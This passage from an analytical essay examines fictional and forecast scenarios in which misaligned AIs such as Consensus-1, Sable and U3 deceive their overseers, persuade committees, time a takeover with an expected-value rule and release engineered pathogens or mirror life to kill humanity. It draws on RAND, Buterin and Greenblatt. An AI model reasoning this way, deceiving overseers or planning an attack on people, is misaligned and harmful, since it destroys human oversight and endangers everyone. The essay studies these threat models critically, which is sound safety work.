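A disease also leaves intact the data centres, power stations and chip plants that the AI wants, whereas a nuclear war would destroy many of them. This advantage matters most to an AI like Consensus-1, which no longer needs people to run these facilities.

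### What stands in the way

Some people would never be exposed to the disease. Crews at sea, polar researchers and people on remote islands see few outsiders, and many more people would isolate themselves once they realised how deadly the pandemic was.

People also differ in their genes, health and past infections, so a disease rarely affects everyone the same way. Before doctors had effective drugs, HIV killed almost everyone it infected, but a small minority of people have a genetic variant that protects them from most strains.

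Amesh Adalja, an infectious-disease doctor, goes further and argues in *The Second Lens* that no infectious disease could plausibly cause human extinction. Modern sanitation, food handling and mosquito control hold back most other diseases, so he thinks only a virus that spreads through the air or in droplets could cause a true pandemic. Such a virus spreads well when infected people feel healthy enough to go to work and meet their friends. If it made most of them seriously ill, they would stay in bed, and everyone else would become more careful. A pandemic virus therefore has to cause mostly mild illness, so it will fall far short of killing everyone.

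Adalja recognises that HIV is the hard case for this argument. It spread around the world and killed at least 40 million people because those infected can feel well for about a decade while remaining contagious. He replies that HIV spreads through blood and other body fluids, which slowed it down and staggered the deaths over 40 years. That explains why HIV didn't overwhelm society, but it doesn't address what would happen if a disease combined HIV's long delay before illness with the speed of an airborne virus.

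Esvelt worries about this combination. He accepts that many natural diseases face a trade-off between killing people and spreading, but says it applies when a disease kills its victims before they can pass it on. If victims become ill only after they stop being contagious, the trade-off doesn't limit how many die. He also doubts that the limits on what evolution produces would constrain an engineer. He acknowledges that traditional biosecurity researchers see this differently, and many people would dispute his view of what engineering can do. Adalja explains well why natural respiratory diseases haven't threatened our species, but his argument is weaker for an engineered disease.

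Even a disease without symptoms could be detected, because anything that spreads quickly through the population becomes more common in samples taken from it. Esvelt proposes regularly reading all the genetic material in wastewater, including from aeroplanes, and looking for sequences whose frequency is growing exponentially. Experts would then examine anything new. This would warn people that something was spreading, but they would still need protective equipment and a treatment.

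*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses a 2022 forecasting tournament to derive the chance that a genetically engineered pandemic, if one occurred, would cause extinction. The chance was 0.2% based on the forecasts of superforecasters, people with an excellent record of prediction, and 3.9% based on those of experts in the field. The tournament counted any fall in the population below 5,000 as extinction. The experts' figure is about twenty times the superforecasters', but both groups thought that an engineered pandemic would very probably leave survivors. Neither figure is specifically about a pandemic planned by a superintelligence.

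### Wildfire and stealth

*Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Esvelt et al., Geneva Centre for Security Policy, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of catastrophic pandemic. One, the "wildfire" pandemic, is fast, obvious and very deadly. It could bring down a society before it killed most of the population, because the people who provide food, water, power and law enforcement would die or refuse to go to work. Esvelt thinks smallpox, which killed about 30% of those who caught its main form, is the only known disease that might spread and kill enough to have this effect today.

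A "stealth" pandemic would infect most of humanity with few symptoms and cause serious harm years later. By the time the first victims fell ill, it would be too late to prevent infection, and everyone would be racing to find a treatment.

Wildfire and stealth pandemics call for different defences. In a wildfire pandemic, essential workers need protective equipment good enough that they will trust it and come to work, while everyone else stays at home until there is enough for them too. A stealth pandemic calls for early warning, and then for experts whom people will believe when they say that an apparently harmless infection is dangerous. Better ventilation and germicidal lights would slow the spread indoors. In both cases GCSP is concerned with the collapse of civilisation, which is a much lower threshold than extinction.

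Clymer's story, with its lockdowns and failing food supply, is the closest to a wildfire pandemic. That kind of pandemic suits an AI that wants to destroy rival states quickly.

Sable's virus is nearer to the stealth type. The month between the mild cold and the cancers is much shorter than the delay Esvelt has in mind, but it is long enough for the virus to spread around the world. A wildfire pandemic would empty the power stations Sable relies on of their workers. A race for a treatment doesn't threaten Sable, because Sable supplies the treatment itself.

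The pathogens in *AI 2027* spread undetected, then kill within hours of being triggered. This combination suits the AI best, because people get no early warning and no time to look for a cure. It is also the hardest to achieve, since the pathogens must stay hidden until they have reached nearly everyone and then all work as planned. The 2026 sequel doesn't reveal which type its AIs have prepared, because they never release anything.

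### RAND's attempt to describe extinction

RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who proposed and led the study, explains the approach in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and all three were sceptical about AI doom. They tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they didn't count the collapse of society as extinction.

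They considered nuclear war, pathogens and changes to the climate. They concluded that an AI that launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably still leave survivors, because people are too numerous and too spread out. Ordinary global warming wouldn't kill everyone either, but mass-producing much more powerful greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable. They judged that threat real, though they weren't sure what an AI would contribute to it.

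Pathogens came somewhere in between. Vermeer writes that a combination of pathogens could probably be almost 100% lethal and that an AI could spread it around the world quickly. The main difficulty would be infecting communities that had isolated themselves, or killing them in some other way. He calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat, but the report itself is slightly more cautious, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). Vermeer and his colleagues couldn't determine whether the scenario was a likely extinction risk, but wrote that they "cannot rule out the possibility". They also noted that an attacker might combine several methods, and that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

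RAND lists four things an AI would need to do to succeed. It would have to aim at human extinction, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade or deceive people so that they helped it and didn't notice what it was doing, and keep running without human maintainers. Vermeer thinks the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing.

*AI 2027* gives Consensus-1 all four items on RAND's list before it releases anything. Sable and U3 can deceive people and get access to laboratories, but both still need human labour when they attack. By RAND's standard they can't yet cause extinction, and their pathogens don't kill everyone in either story. RAND's list also suggests that an AI that couldn't persuade or deceive people would have trouble preparing a pathogen, however good it was at biology.

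The RAND study's hypothesis sets a high bar, so its failure to rule out extinction by pathogen is fairly weak evidence that such an extinction could happen. But RAND considered only methods that people already worry about. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a superintelligence that boils the oceans with the waste heat from its reactors, and a study of nuclear weapons, pathogens and greenhouse gases can't show whether that is possible. Vermeer's claim that none of RAND's extinction scenarios could happen by accident also applies only to the methods RAND studied.

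### Mirror life

Mirror life, one of U3's weapons in Clymer's story, could get around some of these obstacles. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed or right-handed forms. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. No such organism exists, and evolution couldn't produce one from existing life, because it would have to reverse all the molecules at once.

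In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) warned that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. The 38 researchers included some who had hoped to make mirror bacteria themselves, and most had initially doubted that the danger was serious. Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shapes of their molecules, so mirror bacteria might escape many of the defences of humans, animals and plants. Many of the viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack them. Adamala and colleagues couldn't rule out mirror bacteria spreading across many ecosystems and causing lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

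This matters for Adalja's argument, because he makes an exception for pathogens that don't depend on their hosts. His example is a fungus that lives on dead plants in a pond and kills any frog it infects. The fungus doesn't need the frog to survive, so it doesn't need to be mild. He thinks people are safe from such threats because they can avoid or remove the source and develop drugs. If Adamala and colleagues are right, mirror bacteria could live in soil and water too, but in so many places that people couldn't avoid them. Antibiotics and resistant crops might protect some people and fields, but nobody could deploy them across the whole natural world.

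Even so, they don't claim that mirror bacteria would kill every human. They call their analysis "necessarily uncertain" and think people could protect themselves to a limited degree. In 2024, they thought creating mirror life was probably at least a decade away and would take large investments and major technical advances. They recommended against doing or funding research aimed at creating it, but supported continued research on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful in medicine.

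Later assessments have mostly agreed. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) treats catastrophic harm as plausible, although no self-replicating mirror organism exists, according to ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026). The United Nations University reports that the UN's Scientific Advisory Board considers the risks of mirror molecules low and those of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high". The US National Academies have held a workshop on the science and how it might be governed. These bodies were largely responding to the same 2024 analysis, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had investigated the question independently.

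Two of the 2024 authors write in Think Global Health that someone could build mirror bacteria within 10 to 30 years, and RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* cites expert estimates of a few decades. That leaves governments time to prevent it, but *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, July 2026) found that governments hadn't yet set out any policy response.

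U3 has mirror life within months, so Clymer must assume that a superhuman AI could do decades of difficult laboratory work in that time. Even if it could, mirror life would be an awkward weapon for an AI that wanted to keep some people alive, because nobody could recall it once it was released. That wouldn't be a drawback for an AI that had no use for people, animals or crops.

### A world with better defences

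The obstacles could also grow before anyone builds a superintelligence, as Vitalik Buterin argues in *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025). He expects superhuman AI to take longer than the scenario does, but his main objection is that the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. The scenario's own infographic shows cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029, and Buterin thinks a world that can do that should be much harder to infect in 2030.

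Buterin begins with fairly ordinary measures, such as air filters, ventilation, germicidal ultraviolet light, sensors that quickly detect new viruses, and ways to strengthen the immune system. He guesses that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by 3, and a modest boost to immunity by 1.5, which multiply to a factor of 18. Epidemiologists measure contagiousness by R0, the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak dies out if preventive measures bring that average below 1. Buterin concludes that cutting transmission by a factor of 10 to 20 would stop every existing airborne disease, including measles.

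The calculation is a little optimistic. Epidemiologists usually put the R0 of measles between 12 and 18, so an 18-fold reduction would only just stop it at the top of that range, and a tenfold reduction wouldn't stop it. The three measures also have to work independently, and immediate warnings require a test that can recognise a disease nobody has seen before. Still, much smaller reductions would slow a pandemic and give people time to respond.

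Buterin says an all-out biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous, and he doesn't promise that humanity would win. He also says the biological defences he describes don't cover mirror life or mosquito-sized killer drones, though he doubts that either could give the AI a sudden, clean victory. But he thinks defences don't need to be perfect. If an attack had a high chance of even partly failing, an AI already in a powerful position might decide not to risk it.

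Buterin adds three conditions. First, local authorities must control physical security, and the leading AI mustn't control all of them. Second, that AI must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once. Third, it mustn't control public information so completely that nobody wants to be defended. Buterin is more optimistic than most security experts about the second condition, because defenders could use AI to find the flaws in critical software before releasing it. For the third, he wants a more fragmented internet and personal AIs that run on people's own devices and are loyal to them. If the important decisions all fall within a few years, it might be enough for politicians, civil servants and some company employees to have good personal AIs by then.

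Replying in the comments on his own post about the essay, Kokotajlo agrees that careful preparation could foil any particular attack if a friendly superintelligence helped. But in the race ending nobody learns to make an AI loyal to anyone, so there is no trustworthy AI to put on people's devices. The best AIs are all misaligned, and they would design the sensors and medicines. They could advertise impressive defence projects and quietly neglect the ones that would stop them.

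Tom Davidson, another commenter, thought people might notice the neglect. OpenBrain's staff could ask human experts for their best defence ideas and compare these with the AI's list, and a good idea missing from the AI's list would look suspicious. Kokotajlo compared this to OpenAI, which hasn't adopted every reform that outsiders think would prevent a dangerous concentration of power. People don't agree on which reforms are needed, so they don't treat the omission as proof of bad intentions. Lukas Finnveden objected that if everyone at OpenBrain pushed for better defences, the pressure would be much greater than anything OpenAI faces. Kokotajlo accepted this, but he was imagining leaders who trust Agent-5 and only a few worried employees.

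They also disagreed about timing. Kokotajlo feared that a friendly AI six months behind the leader would be too late, and said he would feel better if several American companies were within three months of one another. Davidson thought six months might not matter much, since building factories and infrastructure takes years anyway.

Buterin's argument depends heavily on his claim that if the strongest AI can cover the fields with factories, the second-strongest can put filters and lamps in our buildings. He doesn't explain where a second AI on humanity's side would come from, and in *AI 2027* the main rival has already made a deal with Agent-5. Kokotajlo's reply is stronger against wearable devices that print medicines than against air filters. People can make and test filters without help from a superintelligence, and filters installed in 2026 would still be in place in 2030. Kokotajlo agrees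 that longer timelines leave more room for defence, but he says little else about what such simple measures would achieve.

The dispute matters less for Consensus-1 than for the other AIs. Consensus-1 has an army of drones, so a failed pathogen would only be an inconvenience. U3 and Sable attack from much weaker positions, and a failed pandemic could expose them. Good air filters would probably do more to protect people from an AI in that weaker position than from Consensus-1.

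Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect any of this to do much against a superintelligence. On their website, If Anyone Builds It, they argue that if one country's laboratories refused to make dangerous DNA, the AI could pay a laboratory elsewhere or build its own, and that any channel that let it do good would also let it do harm. This may be true of a superintelligence with years to work and plenty of money, but less obviously of Sable during the pandemic.

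Yudkowsky also commented under Kokotajlo's post that people don't usually build defences in advance, and recent American policy partly supports him. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reported in February 2026 that the United States didn't require companies selling synthetic DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences, although two senators had just introduced a bill to require it. The government had also cut nearly a quarter of its health department's staff the year before.

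### What today's models can do

As far as anyone can tell, current AI systems are far from being able to design the pathogens in these stories. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a trial for the nonprofit Active Site in which 153 novices attempted five biology laboratory tasks, some using AI models from mid-2025 and others with only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. Participants often named YouTube as their most useful resource, according to Transformer.

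If the two groups were about the same size, those percentages mean that roughly four people succeeded in one and five in the other. The trial is therefore good evidence that the models of the time didn't turn beginners into competent laboratory workers, but with so few successes it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. It also doesn't cover newer models.

The models look far more capable on written tests. In the spring of 2025 OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory problems. Transformer reports that models generally speed up experts' research but confuse novices with flattery, missing detail and poor judgement. Most of the biosecurity experts it interviewed were more worried about sophisticated attackers than about beginners.

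In September 2026 Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached its CB-1 threshold, which concerns significant help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns novel ones. CB-2 is closer to the stories, since all three AIs in them design something new. But both thresholds measure how much a model helps people who want a weapon, and a model could reach either without being able to cause extinction.

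For similar reasons, we can't infer much about a superintelligence from a trial that measured how well novices could carry out laboratory work with advice from a chatbot. Consensus-1 has robots, and Sable bribes trained researchers. The trial is more relevant to U3, whose young staff follow instructions through earbuds, but U3 could choose its recruits and supervise them for months. Even if the novices had done very well, the trial would have shown that AI can teach people existing techniques, not that it could design a disease unlike any other.

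A superintelligence would presumably know far more biology than any human, but it would still have to find out how its pathogen behaved. Although it could learn a good deal from simulations and laboratory experiments, it couldn't test the pathogen on eight billion people with different immune systems, habits and hiding places without starting a pandemic. It would therefore have to attack without knowing how many people would survive.

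## Why is persuasion not left to finish the job?

It seems strange for an AI to switch from persuasion to killing when persuasion has worked so well. In *AI 2027*, persuasion has by then helped to put one AI in charge of two governments and their armies without a battle. Releasing a pathogen is a gamble for the AI, because nobody can know in advance how many people the pathogen will miss.

Persuasion can complete a takeover, as it more or less does in *AI 2027*, but it can't easily cause human extinction, because even a very persuasive AI couldn't expect to talk everyone into dying. It might shrink the population by encouraging people to have fewer children, but that would take generations, and a few communities that ignored the advice could keep the species going. Why, then, would an AI that had won control, or could win it, want humans extinct? The authors answer part of this question in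 the stories or in essays, and readers have to infer the rest.

### Ten people or eight billion

One explanation is about numbers. It is an inference, since none of the authors spells it out.

Governments and companies act through small groups. The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* casts ten votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, and six are enough. If an AI had a 90% chance of persuading each member of such a committee, and each member decided independently, it would have a 99.8% chance of getting at least six votes.

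An AI with a 90% chance of persuading each person would usually fail if it needed to persuade all ten people in a group. Its chance of success would be 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, and with a hundred people it would fall below one in 30,000. To have an even chance of persuading all eight billion people in the world, its failure rate could be no higher than about one in 11.5 billion.

The assumption of independence matters because members of a real committee read the same memos and talk to one another, so one damaging piece of evidence could turn them all at once. If they always agreed, the AI's chance of winning the vote would equal its chance of winning any one member, 90%. This may be why Agent-5 puts so much effort into controlling what evidence the committee sees.

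If an AI persuaded 99.9% of humanity, far more than any experiment suggests is possible, eight million people would remain unpersuaded. But a pathogen that killed 99.9% of humanity would also leave eight million people alive. To bring the population below 5,000, the threshold for extinction in the 2022 forecasting tournament, it would have to kill all but one in every 1.6 million people. So the weapon isn't enough on its own either, and Consensus-1 needs drones to kill the people in bunkers and submarines.

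People the AI failed to persuade would probably be more dangerous to it than the same number of pandemic survivors. The survivors would be scattered and hungry, without industry to supply them, whereas people in a working society would still have electricity, money and a way to reach one another. But those who trusted the AI would outnumber the unpersuaded by about a thousand to one and could keep them in check. In *AI 2027*, rivals outperform the officials who refuse to use Agent-5, and even suspicious people often become less wary after long conversations with it because it is "so darn lovable and wise".

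The arithmetic shows that persuasion can't win everyone over, but rulers have always lived with some dissent. Incomplete persuasion gives an AI a reason to kill people only if a few dissenters could seriously harm it.

### Keeping what persuasion has won

Nate Soares argues in his essay *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that people who have just built one superintelligence could build a second, which could be a problem for the first. The AI could try to prevent this by watching everyone closely, but people would try to subvert the surveillance, so he thinks destroying humanity would be easier.

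A commenter under the essay replied that using several superintelligent guards to surveil each person would take little energy compared with what the person's own body uses, and that the guards could also run the place where the humans lived.

An AI could also guard the equipment instead of the people. Training an advanced model takes many specialised chips, which come from a few very large factories. Consensus-1 runs on the chips of both superpowers and commands their armies, so a few dissenters with laptops would pose little danger to it. Soares's argument works better for Sable and U3, which can't yet guard that equipment and have good reason to fear a rival. Both turn to violence partly because of that fear.

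People can stop trusting an AI even if nobody builds a new one, and killing them removes that risk. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, more than half of the effect of a conversation with an AI had gone after a month, though officials in *AI 2027* talk to theirs every day, which may keep the effect from fading. Rival AIs can also argue back, as Elara-3 does in the sequel. A single discovery, such as proof that Agent-5's interpretability tool was a fake, could destroy trust built over years of good behaviour.

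None of the stories makes that last point outright, and *AI 2027* partly contradicts it. In that story, people trust Consensus-1 more with each week without treachery, so the effect of persuasion grows over time. For an AI in that position, exposure would be a much greater risk than people forgetting what it had persuaded them of.

Clymer also gives speed as a reason for U3's violence. U3 has the equivalent of about a minute between an engineer's keystrokes to consider what the engineer is typing and which reply would inspire the most trust. Once it works a thousand times faster than a human expert, waiting a week for a committee to decide is like waiting about 19 years.

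But Agent-5 in *AI 2027* puts up with similarly slow decisions. It still asks officials for permission, even though a century passes inside its collective in the first half of 2028. Slow decisions are a problem mainly for an AI whose rivals are catching up.

### When to attack

*AI 2027* explains that Agent-5 doesn't attempt a coup in December 2027 because people could probably still shut it down, and that Consensus-1 waits because each month of growth improves its chances.

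A simple rule makes this reasoning easier to examine. The rule is only an illustration and doesn't come from any of the stories. Suppose that an AI should attack only if

qG > (1 − q)L + W

Here q is the chance that the attack succeeds, G is what the AI gains if it does, L is what the AI loses if it fails, and W is the value of the human labour that the AI still needs and would lose by killing people. The left side is the expected gain. The right side is the expected loss from failure, plus the lost labour. Rearranging the terms gives the chance of success that the AI needs:

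q > (L + W) / (G + L)

Suppose an AI would gain 10 from a successful attack and lose 100 from a failed one, because people would shut it down for good. Suppose also that the labour it still needs is worth 5. Then attacking is worthwhile only if q, the probability of success, exceeds 105/110, or about 95%. Only the relative sizes of these values matter.

Suppose the AI then spends a few years winning trust and building robots. It would lose only 20 if an attack failed, because it has machines to defend itself and people are slower to suspect it. It also no longer needs human labour. A 67% chance of success is now enough to make an attack worthwhile.

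| Situation (G = 10 throughout) | L | W | q must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can shut the AI down, and it needs their labour | 100 | 5 | 95% |
| Robots have replaced human labour, but people can still shut the AI down | 100 | 0 | 91% |
| The AI could survive a failed attack, but it still needs human labour | 20 | 5 | 83% |
| The AI could survive a failed attack and needs no human labour | 20 | 0 | 67% |

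With these numbers, most of the difference comes from the smaller loss. A reader commenting on Clymer's story raised the same issue, objecting that people would blame the AI for a pandemic that came from nowhere and that an enraged public would destroy it. Sable avoids this by making the outbreak look like one researcher's foolishness. Dependence on human labour can also be decisive. If W is as large as G, no chance of success is high enough. An AI that would stop running if the people who maintain it died is in this position.

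In *AI 2027*, persuasion prepares for the use of weapons rather than replacing it. The AI gets its robots because people trust it. Together, trust and robots make an attack more likely to succeed and reduce the chance of success the AI needs to justify one. An AI that attacked as soon as it had a suitable pathogen would give up most of that advantage.

U3 attacks early anyway because a rival may overtake it if it waits, a risk the rule doesn't include. If D is the expected loss from waiting, the AI needs q > (L + W − D) / (G + L). With the original numbers and a D of 40, the threshold drops from 95% to 59%. With a D of 94, it drops to 10%, so an AI that expects to lose nearly everything by waiting might attack even if it would probably fail.

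In the 2026 sequel, Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of taking over at only 10% and don't expect it to improve, yet they offer a settlement before using their weapons. The rule leaves out that option too, since it covers only whether to attack. It also compares an attack now with no attack ever, so it can't explain why an AI would wait after passing the threshold. By late 2029 everyone knows that humans would lose a fight with Consensus-1, but it waits another half a year.

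The rule also assumes the AI knows q. The AI would have to estimate it without a rehearsal, and people disagree widely about it. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book calls its central thesis unproven and lists whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity as one of three questions the book leaves open. Finally, the rule counts dead people only as lost workers. An AI that cared about people even slightly would need a larger gain before it attacked.

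### What readers will believe

The reasons so far are ones an AI might have. Some of the plot is also there because the authors have to convince their readers.

*AI 2027* leaves out mind control partly because such claims "naturally engender skepticism", and Yudkowsky and Soares slowed Sable down because a faster story would have felt less plausible. None of the writers says they chose a pathogen because readers would find it believable, so this is an inference.

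A deadly virus seems a fairly safe choice for the end of the story. A writer can report that a virus is deadly without designing it, and readers who lived through Covid-19 can imagine the lockdowns. But if a writer reports that an AI's speech won over everyone on Earth, readers will wonder what the AI said, and no human author can write a speech that persuasive.

A weapon also gives a story a definite ending. *AI 2027* compares guessing a superintelligence's strategy to predicting the chess moves of a much better player. It guesses anyway, because "much of the value of our project would be lost" if it said only that the superintelligence would find a way to win. Clymer felt much the same about U3's war plan.

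Without its last few lines, *AI 2027* would end in a world with cures for most diseases, no poverty and a Dow Jones index above one million. An AI that nobody can overrule would be permanently in charge, but many readers would probably think things had gone rather well. The pathogens in those last lines make it clear that things have gone badly. Laine's forecast and *Gradual Disempowerment* have no such moment, and it is harder to say when their worlds go wrong.

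The more a pathogen is there to serve the plot, the weaker it is as evidence about a real AI. It can also make the story less convincing. Gary Marcus found the Sable plot too improbable to take seriously, and readers who reject the plague may also reject the takeover, even though people could lose control without a plague.

### Would an AI in control need to kill anyone?

Suppose that L and W both fall to zero, because nobody can hurt the AI and it needs nobody's labour. Any gain, however small, then gives it a reason to attack, but a similarly small reason to keep people alive could outweigh that gain. Consensus-1 has already won and is roughly in this position by mid-2030. It kills people because they are in the way, a decision that is harder to explain than U3's or Sable's.

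Soares argues in his essay that indifference would be enough for an AI to destroy life on Earth. Living things contain a lot of energy, which an AI could use to do whatever it wanted a little faster. He recalls that burning a square metre of the living world yields about ten times as much energy as a day of sunlight on the same area, though he admits he hasn't checked the figure for years. The extra speed might let the AI reach galaxies that the expansion of the universe would otherwise carry out of its range.

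Soares argues that the AI could take the Earth's energy as well as the sun's, even though the sun has far more. If it surrounded the sun with solar collectors, the Earth would freeze, so people would die even if the AI never touched them.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment under the essay that Soares hadn't put numbers on any of this. He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. The main drawback of sparing people would be delay, since industry growing at full speed would wreck the places where they live. He thought keeping the Earth habitable would slow the AI down by closer to a month than a year.

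A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Christiano pointed out that most societies would spend much more than that on all sorts of goals, such as avoiding the deaths of people they mostly don't care about, or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. An AI wouldn't have to care much about people to spend that small a share of its resources on them. He thought a takeover was reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but that the chance was more like 50% than 99%.

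Ryan Greenblatt reaches a similar conclusion in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), which he describes as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. He guesses that if misaligned AIs take over, about half of the people alive will die on average and the chance of extinction is about 25%.

He considers three causes of death. He gives the largest, industrial expansion, a 15% chance of causing extinction. He thinks there is an 85% chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, but a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough. Multiplying 85% by the remaining 80% gives about a 70% chance that people survive for this reason alone, and the possibility of a stronger motive raises that chance further. Killing during the takeover, or to hold on to power afterwards, adds about 5% to the risk of extinction. An active wish to kill people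 or change them beyond recognition adds about 4%.

An AI might have its small motive because it cares about people a little, perhaps as a result of its training, or because somebody else, such as aliens it expects to meet, might pay it to keep people alive. The second reason sounds outlandish, but Soares also finds it plausible that an AI would store copies of people's brains and sell them to aliens, which may be one use for the brain scans in *AI 2027*.

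### A small price and no motive

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky responds to a cruder version of the argument that an AI would spare humans because it would lose little by doing so. Some people who want faster AI progress claim that the solar system is so large that a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone. Yudkowsky calculates that an AI collecting all the sun's light would give up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of it by leaving a gap for the Earth. For Bernard Arnault, a businessman with about $170 billion, that fraction is $77. Arnault can afford to send you $77, but he won't do it unless he wants to.

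Yudkowsky also doesn't think that people could pay for their sunlight by trading with the AI. Economists since David Ricardo have known that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. But this reasoning assumes that both countries continue to exist. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but people sent many of them to the glue factory because that work was no longer worth the price of hay. Similarly, an AI could probably get more from the Earth's share of sunlight than people could offer in exchange for it.

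Yudkowsky also has to explain why an AI would want all the sunlight. His example is o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. In a hacking exercise, the program o1 was supposed to attack had failed to start, and o1 found an unintended way around the fault instead of giving up. Yudkowsky thinks that training AIs to solve harder problems makes them more tenacious in general, and that a company whose AI was content with one solar panel would replace it with a more ambitious one. This is a reason to expect some AI to expand as far as it can, but it doesn't show that such an AI would care about nothing else.

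Yudkowsky and Greenblatt hardly disagree about how few resources an AI would need to spare humanity. Yudkowsky's figure for the sunlight and Greenblatt's for keeping people alive are both below a billionth. Yudkowsky also says that his essay refutes only the claim that the size of the solar system will protect us, and he accepts that an AI that wanted to keep everyone alive could do it with a small part of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. So the Arnault comparison doesn't refute Greenblatt, whose argument depends on the AI having a motive. The comparison also slightly understates that motive, because people built the AI and filled its training with their own concerns, which sets humanity apart from the billions of other things an AI might use its resources for.

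The main disagreement is over whether that would make an AI care. Soares thinks that getting an AI to care about people even slightly, and to keep caring as it became far more intelligent, would be almost as hard as aligning it completely. Christiano considers this overconfident, because preferences form in messy ways and there are many ways an AI could come to care a little about the civilisation that created it. He could accept a 50% chance that an AI would care, but not 10%. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes couldn't go above 10–15%. These are all guesses about a kind of mind nobody has studied, so it isn't surprising that they differ so much.

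An AI's slight concern for humans could also go wrong. Soares thinks an AI is moderately likely to care about something rather like humans, but he expects it to build an improved version and let the originals die. The small creatures who approve reports all day at the end of *AI 2027* are an example. Greenblatt counts it as killing people to change them this drastically without their consent, or to scan their brains if they wouldn't accept that on reflection.

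### Which AIs would have a reason

Christiano and Greenblatt both think an AI might kill people to win. Christiano thinks the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover is a conflict between powerful AIs. A few days' head start makes almost no difference to how much an AI civilisation can eventually reach, but it could decide which of two competing AIs gets most of it. Soares expects fights between AIs to be short, because he thinks one AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. Christiano also thinks a weak AI might kill a lot of people because it had no other way to make sure they weren't a threat.

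This fits U3 very well, since it is physically weak and its rivals are catching up. It also fits Sable, which kills more selectively. Greenblatt notes that killing fewer people might help an AI keep human allies while it still needs them, and Sable and U3 both save the people who work for them. U3 keeps sparing people after it no longer needs them, because doing so takes very few resources.

Greenblatt lists three conditions in which a small motive to spare people might not be enough: the AI is impatient, it is competing with other AIs, or it never gets round to acting on such a minor wish. Consensus-1 has already shown that it is patient, and it has no rivals and no war to win. The killing therefore makes sense mainly if it doesn't care about people at all. *AI 2027* comes close to saying this when it compares Agent-4's concern for humans to most people's concern for insects. But most people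 have never set out to exterminate insects and instead kill them by building on the land where they live, which is nearer to what Soares describes.

*AI 2027* hints at the same thing. In the story, the robot economy grows too fast to avoid pollution, and its spread into areas where people live would have met resistance earlier. If Consensus-1 had kept covering the prairies for another few years without cleaning up, people might have died without any pathogen, in which case the pathogen would save it a little time and trouble. This explanation isn't given in *AI 2027*, but it is more convincing than the idea that a few billion harmless people were an obstacle to a superintelligence.

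Yudkowsky and Soares think human survival is possible but unlikely. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on their book's website, they say that an AI would most likely consume the Earth for resources and wipe out humanity in the process. They don't mean the book's title to express complete certainty, and compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, when a brilliant doctor might conceivably save the friend's life but leave them paralysed.

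Greenblatt doesn't think that whether 25% or 90% of people die should change what anyone does about AI, since people would lose control of their future either way. A commenter on Soares's essay thought that a public warning that everyone will die ought to be accurate, because most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who gets the distant galaxies. Similarly, the commenter said, climate activists shouldn't claim that missing the next emissions target will soon kill everyone on Earth.
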